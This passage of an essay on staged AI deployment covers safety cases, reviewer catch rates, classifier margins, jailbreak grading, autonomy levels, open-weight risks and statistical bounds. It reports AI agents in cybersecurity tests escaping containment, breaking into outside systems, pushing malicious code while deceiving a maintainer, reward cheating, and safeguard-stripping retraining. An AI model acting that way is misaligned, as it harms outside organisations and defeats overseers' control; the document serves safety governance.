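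A baseline fixed at a date before modern AI avoids the upward drift, and OpenAI's biology threshold uses one. Such a baseline does not help with the risk of losing control of an AI system, because that risk has no equivalent baseline without AI, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out. Marginal risk works best where the harm would be the same without the new system. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), for developers of general-purpose AI models, exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is free to download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but its users could still suffer from its mistakes.

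### Checked outputs and vetted users

When a person checks every output, harm requires two failures, one by the system and one by the reviewer. Suppose an AI prescriber makes a mistake in 5% of cases and a physician catches 90% of the mistakes. Wrong prescriptions then reach 0.5% of patients. A second physician who also catches 90% would reduce this to 0.05%, but only if the two physicians' misses are independent. Physicians who read the same incomplete record will often miss the same error.

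The people running a pilot therefore need to measure the reviewers' catch rate, which they can do by slipping known mistakes into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. This ground would fail if the catch rate were low, or if any action took effect before the reviewer saw it.

A case in July 2026 shows both the value and the limits of human checks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent in a cybersecurity test tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI acknowledged that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, which a more capable agent might defeat.

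Vetting users protects against misuse but not malfunction, and it fails as soon as somebody outside the group gets access. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to about 40 organisations. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat had used the model since the day it was announced (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

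Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, so the known harm was small. David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the 40 organisations probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". The starting set is therefore large if each employee with a login counts as a member.

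### Precedent and proof

A developer can also point to a similar system that has caused no trouble. The European code normally requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, but it exempts a "similarly safe or safer model". To use this exemption, developers must explain in a report to the European Commission's AI Office why an older model is a safe reference and why the new one is similar enough to it.

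A precedent supports a starting set only if people used the older system enough for any harm to show, and if the new system resembles it in the ways that matter. Even models from the same family can behave differently. In the test incidents described below, three Claude models each reached real computer systems while believing, at least at first, that they were in a simulation. One recognised that its target was real and continued, another talked itself out of the correct conclusion, and the third stopped.

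Formal proof gives the most certainty, but about the narrowest claims. An engineer could prove, for example, that the software around an acne prescriber never issues a drug that is not on the approved list. That guarantee would fail if someone found a counterexample or if the mathematical model didn't match the running system. Even a perfect proof would not show that the drug suits the patient. For a general-purpose model, engineers can't yet state the claim they would need to prove, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmless answer. The European code lists techniques with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among its examples of safeguards, but for now proof is more useful for the controls around a model than for the model itself.

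### Safety cases

A safety case puts these grounds together. AISI follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. It needs a precise claim about what "safe" means and an argument connecting the evidence to that claim. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars now use it too.

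A safety case for the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No more than one patient in 1,000 gets a prescription that a careful physician would have refused. |
| Argument | The system can choose only from a short list of treatments, and two physicians must approve each choice, so a serious error has to get past both of them. |
| Evidence | Tests of the software that enforces the list, and the physicians' catch rate on planted mistakes. |
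| What would overturn it | A prescription outside the list, a low catch rate, or signs that the physicians approve cases without reading them. |

Writing the case out this way shows where it is weak. The evidence has to show that the physicians fail independently, and a count of approved prescriptions would not show that. The case also doesn't cover patient 101, whose prescription no physician approves beforehand.

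AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" more readily than the discipline behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that safety cases for advanced AI are mostly made after a model is finished, on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aviation, where systems are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case is used only to approve a decision the company has already made. They want developers to begin the safety case at the design stage and continue it until the system is retired.

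This criticism is fair, and AISI partly anticipated it. AISI called its template a proof of concept and noted that a full case would also need arguments about the organisation, such as its safety culture and staff training. But a case written at release can be useful for a starting set if it makes a claim that evidence could disprove.

Current practice is weakest at defining acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on whether it defines acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed but urges the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. If a company doesn't state how much risk is acceptable, it can call a model "acceptably safe" after almost any test result.

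The European code requires more of the developers who sign it. They must justify why a model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

### Testing as a stage of deployment

Most justifications for a starting set rely on tests before release. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that such tests had affected outsiders. The details come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's report. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

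| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | No internet access | No internet access, but the connection was open by mistake | Internet access allowed, for use within the exercise |
| What happened | Agents got past the controls and broke into Hugging Face and other systems, including OpenAI's own | Models entered the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs |
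| Known consequences | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI | In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data | No known real-world harm |
| Discovery | A security alert on 19 July, after missed signs from late May onwards | A review that began on 23 July found incidents dating back to April | A security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began |

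All three organisations were running cybersecurity tests on models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. They did this because safeguards hide what a model can do, which an inability argument has to establish. But with fewer safeguards, a test can be more dangerous than the release it is meant to inform. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such a test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

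OpenAI described its agents' behaviour as misaligned and traced it partly to training that had rewarded cheating. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. That explains much of their behaviour but not all of it, since one model carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic's newest model did stop, which the company finds encouraging, but it cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

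Internal testing therefore needs its own starting set and justification. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI paused some training and now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests.

### Five tests of legitimacy

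Outsiders may have no good reason to accept a starting set, even if it was chosen on plausible grounds. Five tests would help, and the incidents above show why each is needed.

At least some of the evidence should come from people who do not gain from the release. A developer chooses which tests to run, how hard to try and when to stop, and each choice can favour release even if nobody lies. Toh and Jain compare three ways of assigning systems to access tiers and recommend certification by an independent body. Developers can assign tiers quickly but without independent verification, while legislators can assign them with authority but slowly and coarsely. Outside evaluators also need protection. The European code bars developers from retaliating against the outside evaluators it covers, and normally from delaying publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Outside evaluators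 make mistakes too, as AISI's incident shows, so their evidence needs the same scrutiny as the developer's.

The boundary should be precise enough for two people to agree on whether a use falls inside it. "Responsible research" fails this test, while "topical treatments for adults whose acne is not severe" comes close to passing. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions set no limits on where the models could look for their target. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet.

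The boundary should hold without the cooperation of the people or systems inside it. Anthropic's models had been told that there was no internet connection, but nothing prevented them from using one. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". A technical barrier is better than an instruction, but it can also fail. OpenAI had tested its barrier, and the agents still found a way past it. A starting set should therefore pass this test only after serious attempts to break its barrier, and only if there is a second barrier behind it.

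The developer must also be able to see when something goes wrong. Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected them either. During that time, Anthropic's record showed no incidents. A developer can check its monitoring by staging harmless violations and measuring how many are detected and how quickly. Staff must then act on the warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

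The last test is whether outsiders can inspect a rule that states who gets access first and why. Without such a rule, "trusted" can mean large and well connected. The organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview included Microsoft, Apple and Google. Lindner warned that AI-assisted attacks could hit smaller companies hardest. But small companies are unlikely to be invited. Size is also a poor sign of safety, because a large firm has more employees and contractors who might leak access.

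One reply is that verification can be objective. OpenAI checks users' identities instead of choosing partners one by one, and its researcher Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. A published requirement that anyone can try to meet is fairer than an invitation, and it gives rejected applicants a basis for appeal. But an identity check reveals little about what users intend or how well they protect their accounts. OpenAI itself began by limiting its more permissive model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

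A better rule would combine identity with a stated need and a minimum standard of account security. It would also cap the number of people with access, not just the number of organisations. The developer could publish how many applicants of each size it accepted and refused. If more applicants qualified than it could supervise, it could choose among them by lottery.

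## Choosing the next step and drawing its boundary

Once a starting set is in place, the developer has to decide which way to widen it and where to draw the new boundary. SafeOpt uses a formula to pick the next test. A company with a new coding agent could offer it to more customers, connect it to the internet or let it run commands without asking, but it has no formula for ranking these options. Three rules of thumb help, although each has exceptions.

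### Rules for choosing a step

A developer should usually change one dimension at a time, so that it can trace a failure to its cause. Suppose a company offers its coding agent to ten times as many customers and, in the same week, lets it run commands without approval. Reports of deleted files then rise twentyfold. The extra customers alone would explain a tenfold rise, but the company can't tell whether the rest comes from removing the approval step or from new customers who are less careful. If it had made the changes a month apart, it would know which one to reverse.

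This rule can fail because dimensions interact. An agent can leak a company's private files only if it can both read them and contact outsiders. A company could pilot each ability with a separate team, find both safe, and then cause a leak by combining them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports an interaction of this kind. Models trained on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology lacked that knowledge, as intended, but they could still use such text when a search tool supplied it.

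The remedy is to add the second change to a deployment that already includes the first, and to give the combination its own gate. This is slow, since even seven dimensions make 21 pairs. A developer can start with pairs in which one change supplies what the other lacks, such as access to secrets and a way to send them out. The rule shouldn't delay safeguards. A hospital that extends an AI tool to the night shift should add a night supervisor on the same day, even though that makes two changes.

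Reversible steps should come before irreversible ones, for the same reason that SafeMDP checks that it can return before it enters a new state. Anthropic applies this idea to individual actions in its coding agent, Claude Code, which has an auto mode that replaces most requests for the user's approval with automated checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because version control lets the user review the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, must pass a check first.

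But revoking a permission doesn't always undo its effects. A company can take seconds to revoke an agent's permission to delete customer records and still be unable to recover the records already deleted. Reversible steps may also reveal little about the irreversible one. Years of hosted use would not show what people would do with a model's weights once they could retrain it, so a developer can follow the rule and still be no better informed when it reaches the irreversible step.

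It also helps to prefer steps that provide information about the next one, as SafeOpt does when it tests expanders. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automating work on software projects with AI, distinguishes two kinds of trial. In staged mode, the agent only displays the changes it would make, which tests its judgement. In shadow evaluation, it makes the changes on a target outside production, which tests whether its permissions and write operations work. A team that doubts the agent's judgement can resolve that doubt in staged mode and may not need a shadow evaluation. The developer should therefore identify the doubt that is preventing the next step and choose the trial that could resolve it.

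The most informative trial can be a bad idea. A company would learn a great deal about its agent by putting it in an intensive care unit, but the patients would bear the risk. The rules also conflict with each other, because a tiny change along one dimension is easy to trace, but the developer may learn almost nothing from it. In these cases reversibility should usually take priority, since a developer can recover from a step that was confusing or uninformative.

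### A boundary drawn by a classifier

A developer can set different boundaries for the same model by varying its safeguards and who can use it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. If they block a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead.

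Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic put a safety margin between the requests that it allows and the ambiguous ones.

| Kind of request | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Clearly benign | Allowed |
| Probably benign, with a small chance of harm | Blocked as a safety margin |
| Ambiguous, such as finding security vulnerabilities, which could be for defence | Blocked |
| Clearly harmful, such as building a chain of software exploits | Blocked |

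Fable 5's margin was much wider than in any of Anthropic's earlier launches. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic grades them by how far they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets a request through from the safety margin, or sometimes from the ambiguous band, but not from the harmful one.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, which limits what an attacker can do with it.
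- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

By the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic treated this as minor. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. That is good evidence that these answers gave attackers little help, but it doesn't show that the technique couldn't have produced something worse. The minor rating is also debatable, because Anthropic's own scheme lists the search for vulnerabilities as ambiguous, which would put the jailbreak beyond the margin.

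The US government responded to the report by imposing export controls on both models. Developers and governments had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic has since proposed four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily people can find the technique. A scale based on these criteria would let a developer set part of its gate in advance, for example by promising to narrow access after any jailbreak above a given score.

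A wider margin causes more false alarms. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million requests are attacks, and that a classifier stops 90 of them while blocking 1% of harmless requests. With a wider margin, it stops 99 attacks but blocks 3% of harmless requests. Stopping the nine extra attacks then adds about 20,000 false alarms, or roughly 2,200 per attack. That trade-off is easily justified if each attack could shut down a hospital, but unreasonable if each would deface a website.

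Anthropic published measurements of this trade-off in its account of Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions instead of users' requests. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second, more careful check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real dangerous actions.

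False alarms in Fable 5 most affect people who defend computer systems, because their ordinary work resembles an attacker's. Passing blocked requests to an older model reduces the harm, and a trusted tier such as Mythos 5 can give vetted defenders what they need. Without such a tier, a wide margin would leave defenders with weaker tools than the model could provide.

### Assigning tiers

A classifier sorts requests, but developers and regulators also need to sort systems and users. They can do so by the kind of system, who is using it, or how freely it acts.

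Toh and Jain take the first approach in their proposal, MAIAM, and name its three tiers after their purposes. Anyone can use AI for Learning, even anonymously, and its weights can be public because its abilities are limited by design. AI for Exploration serves research and business, and requires registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Full-Scale Frontier AI is for vetted organisations, with complete records of use and no public weights.

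As noted earlier, the highest axis decides the tier. With each of the four axes rated from 1 to 3, the rule is:

T = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety).

Suppose a developer offers a maths tutor for education. The declared purpose suggests tier 1, but if the underlying model is a strong general one that rates 2 for capability, the tutor goes into tier 2. A developer therefore can't lower a system's tier by describing it modestly. A system that has not been shown to be safe may also go up a tier provisionally.

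MAIAM's main weakness in practice is that it sorts whole systems. Read literally, it would reserve Fable 5 for vetted organisations because the underlying model is at the frontier, even though classifiers had blocked the uses that caused most concern. That restriction would be justified only if the classifiers were easy to defeat. Toh and Jain also accept that some developers will publish weights regardless.

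Verifying identity lets a developer hold a user responsible and close their account, but it can separate users only by facts the developer can check. When the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A developer that expects to restrict access for some groups of users should build a way to verify who belongs to them before it has to impose the restriction.

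### How much freedom to give an agent

The third way to assign tiers is by autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It helps on request while the user directs the work. |
| 2 | Collaborator | It shares the planning and the work with the user. |
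| 3 | Consultant | It leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | It asks for approval only in specified risky situations. |
| 5 | Observer | It acts alone, and the user can only monitor it. |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. The same model can write a report at level 1, where the user chooses every source, or at level 3, where the agent plans the research and asks for comments. A developer can therefore raise or lower autonomy without changing the model. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

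A level number alone makes a poor boundary because it doesn't show how little the system may be able to do, as with the acne prescriber. Level names can also mislead. In the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares, "consultant" is the AI's role at level 2 of one and the user's role at level 3 of another. A gate should specify which actions the agent can take and which need a person's approval.

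Users also extend an agent's autonomy without any gate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests and began a quarter of interactive sessions with all permission checks switched off. Experience seems to change how people supervise more than whether they do. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often.

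A high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

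These results undermine the assumption that an agent is safest when a person approves every action. The problem is probably smaller in real use, since the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This difference is consistent with the test results, but the people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who didn't. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

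### The step that cannot be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly every means of correction at once. Toh and Jain point out that it can no longer monitor use, limit the rate of use, close accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse or shut the model down.

Tests of the original model are also weak evidence about modified copies. A developer tests one set of weights, but other people then retrain it, merge it with other models, compress it or connect it to tools, and nobody has to test the result before using it. Retraining can strip out safeguards, as it did with Llama 2-Chat. One team that Toh and Jain cite did the same to a closed model through its developer's retraining service, but in that case the developer could detect the attack and cut off the attacker.

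A developer can respond by testing the worst copy it can make. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and did not harm the models' other abilities. But no defence they tried survived an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. Testing the worst known copy is much better than testing only the original, but a developer can't test attacks that haven't been invented yet, and the weights will still be available when they are.

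Openness has substantial benefits. People can run an open model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, audit it without the developer's permission and rely less on a few companies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that openness spreads the capacity to govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. The foreword to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, points out that people who lack computing power and expertise gain less. A rural clinic that cannot run a model itself, for example, may benefit more from a hosted service.

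Since the developer can't control an open model's users, it has to put the boundary inside the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released as a hosted service in October 2026, ahead of the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose during training, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

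Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
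|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of the increase since Kimi K3. Maier calls the cut modest and notes that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. The removal did serve Moonshot's stated aim of avoiding open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", because K3.1 Pro would otherwise have scored above DeepSeek's model. But this is a marginal-risk argument, so the limit rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

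Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biology because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro was also built on Kimi K3, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch.

Moonshot hosts a model before publishing its weights, which follows the rule of taking reversible steps first and lets outsiders test the model while the developer can still withhold the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that the British and American government institutes examined the model before its planned weight release, due 11 days after launch. They found it well behind the leading American models at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by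 a wide margin*. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary test but leaves little time to repair a model that fails it.

### A ladder for a software agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its software, and eventually to make changes overnight unsupervised. GitHub recommends moving from reports to previews, then to a shadow target if necessary, and finally to direct changes in production. The ladder below splits that last step in two. Its percentages are illustrative, and each gate would also need a minimum number of tasks.

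| Stage | Boundary | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only | The agent reads code and writes reports. Its account cannot change anything. | Engineers confirm 90% of the problems it reports, and it makes no attempt to get around its permissions. |
| 2. Proposals | It drafts changes, and an engineer reviews and applies them. | Engineers accept 90% of the drafts uncorrected, and catch nearly all the bad drafts that the company plants. |
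| 3. Practice copy | It makes changes itself in a disposable copy of the system, with no passwords for the real one. | Its changes have the effects it predicted, none reaches outside the copy, and engineers can undo them all. |
| 4. Supervised changes | It changes one low-stakes live service. An engineer approves each plan and a classifier checks each action. | The classifier stops 95% of planted dangerous commands, and the agent causes no serious harm that nobody asked for. |
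| 5. Unattended changes | It works on the same service without approval. It cannot delete data, reach other services or alter its own permissions. | Good results allow the company to consider a second service. Serious harm returns the agent to stage 4. |

The model, the engineers and the software stay the same throughout, so if something goes wrong the company can look first at the latest increase in the agent's freedom. The first three stages leave the live system untouched unless an engineer applies a change. At stage 3 the company should save the agent's predictions as they are made, because GitHub warns against reconstructing them from logs afterwards.

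At stage 4 the engineer approves plans rather than single commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, though the plans may simply have contained more to object to.

Auto mode's classifier would fail the stage 4 gate if it did no better than the 89% it achieved in Anthropic's experiment. The company could lower the threshold, but it would be better to improve the classifier and remove any permission the agent doesn't need, so that a missed command can do less damage.

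Stage 5 also needs a rule for when the agent is repeatedly blocked. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present. An overnight agent should do the same, since an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions may be looking for a way around its boundary.

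## How much evidence an expansion needs

The software agent's ladder included pass marks for each stage but not the number of tasks over which to measure them. To choose that number, the developer needs to know how large an expansion is justified after a given number of tasks without a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every use of a system has the same probability p of causing a serious incident, and that the uses are independent. The chance that one use is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

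(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the incident rate at about 3/n after n uses without an incident. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons with more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out death rates above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

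After 10,000 uses of an AI system without an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3 in 10,000. If the developer then allows another 100,000 uses, a rate that high would cause about 30 incidents, which would be consistent with the earlier evidence. In general, a next stage k times as large as all past use could cause about 3 × k incidents.

Thirty is a pessimistic figure, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that 95% bounds can backfire when used in further predictions or decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose a patient's treatment involves five AI tools, each with 1,000 clean uses. Adding the five bounds suggests up to 15 incidents per 1,000 patients, but if the total were that high, at least one tool would almost certainly have failed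 already. Together, the five records limit the total to about 3 per 1,000.

### The chance of a clean next stage

A developer may prefer to know how likely the next stage is to pass without an incident. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which specifies how plausible each incident rate was before the evidence came in. The simplest is the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

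Averaged over all those rates, the chance that n uses are clean is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that n + m uses are clean is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m uses are clean, given that n already were:

P(next m clean | n clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The table applies this to a system with 10,000 clean uses. The last column uses the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also regard as neutral. It gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1.

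| Further uses | Incidents at the 95% bound | Chance of none, uniform prior | Chance of none, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Under the uniform prior, a stage as large as all past use has about an even chance of at least one failure. But two supposedly neutral priors disagree by a factor of three in the bottom row, which is one reason *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using any real knowledge available. The uniform prior is also a strange belief for a developer to hold, because it implies a 50% chance that the system fails more than half the time, and nobody would deploy a system they believed that about.

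### Incidents that nobody notices

These formulas use the number of incidents that happened, but a developer can count only the ones it noticed. If it notices a fraction d of them, the rate of noticed incidents is d·p. If it has noticed none, the upper bound on that rate is 3/n, so the upper bound on the true rate p is 3/(d·n).

If people notice only a fifth of incidents, the bound is five times higher. After 10,000 uses with no noticed incidents, it is 15 in 10,000, so the next 100,000 uses could bring 150 incidents. One way to estimate d is to plant known mistakes, as described earlier for physicians who review prescriptions.

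Delays in harm appearing also reduce the evidence. If a harm takes a month to appear, the last month's uses can't yet count as evidence of safety. This matters most when use is growing quickly. If use doubles every month, about half of all uses so far took place in the last month.

A log that counts every failure can still mislead if it doesn't record what kind each one was. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides when a driverless car should intervene, and which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. In their example, a detailed log of 50,000 decisions shows two failures of each kind, while a coarser log would show only four failures. They find that conclusions from coarse logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be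 cautious. An AI developer should therefore record the kind of each failure as well as the total number.

### Starting from justified confidence

Developers usually have some evidence of safety before they deploy. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes how to use this evidence to decide how quickly a fleet of autonomous vehicles can grow. The method needs one number, which assessors have to settle on before operation begins: the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap.

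Conservative Bayesian inference does not require anyone to specify how likely each failure rate is if the system does have a fault. It assumes whichever rate makes the forecast worst, which is why it is called conservative.

Suppose P is 0.9 and the next stage is five times as large as all past operation. The worst fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. Here, it is one with about a 70% chance of staying hidden during past operation. Its chance of staying hidden through the next stage as well is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The calculation then has three steps:

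1. The chance of a clean past is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97.
2. The chance of a clean past and a clean next stage is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.912.
3. Given the clean past, the chance of a clean next stage is 0.912/0.97, or about 0.94.

No other failure rate gives a noticeably lower answer. For the system with 10,000 clean uses, the same method gives at least a 93% chance that the next 100,000 are clean, compared with 9% under the uniform prior. The whole difference comes from the prior belief that the system is probably free of dangerous faults.

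Bishop and colleagues calculate how large P must be for different stages.

| Size of next stage, relative to past use | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 times | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

After a clean record, a developer who thinks a dangerous fault is as likely as not can still be 95% confident that the next stage will be clean, if that stage is a fifth as large as past use. If it is clean, the following stage can be slightly larger. Deployment can grow gradually this way because the developer only has to justify confidence in the next stage, not prove that the incident rate will always be low. For a stage 100 times as large as past use, the developer's prior probability that there is no dangerous fault, P, must be almost as high as the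 confidence sought, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

A growing fleet shortens the calendar period covered. With a constant fleet and a factor of five, two clean months justify another ten. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, and one clean year justifies only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, further years. If a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, the period covered falls to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the period above 15 months.

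P is the weak point, because even expensive checking does not guarantee a high value. According to Bishop and colleagues, the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 was certain to destroy the rocket. A high P is plausible for simple software that blocks any drug outside an approved list, but hardly plausible for a large language model.

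For complex systems, the assessors can instead estimate the probability that the failure rate is below some tiny value. This works as long as failures at that rate would cause almost no harm over the next stage. But a single failure invalidates the argument, and so can an update, unless the developer shows that it made the system no less safe. The problem with updates is a serious limitation for AI models, because developers update them often.

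### Disasters too rare to count

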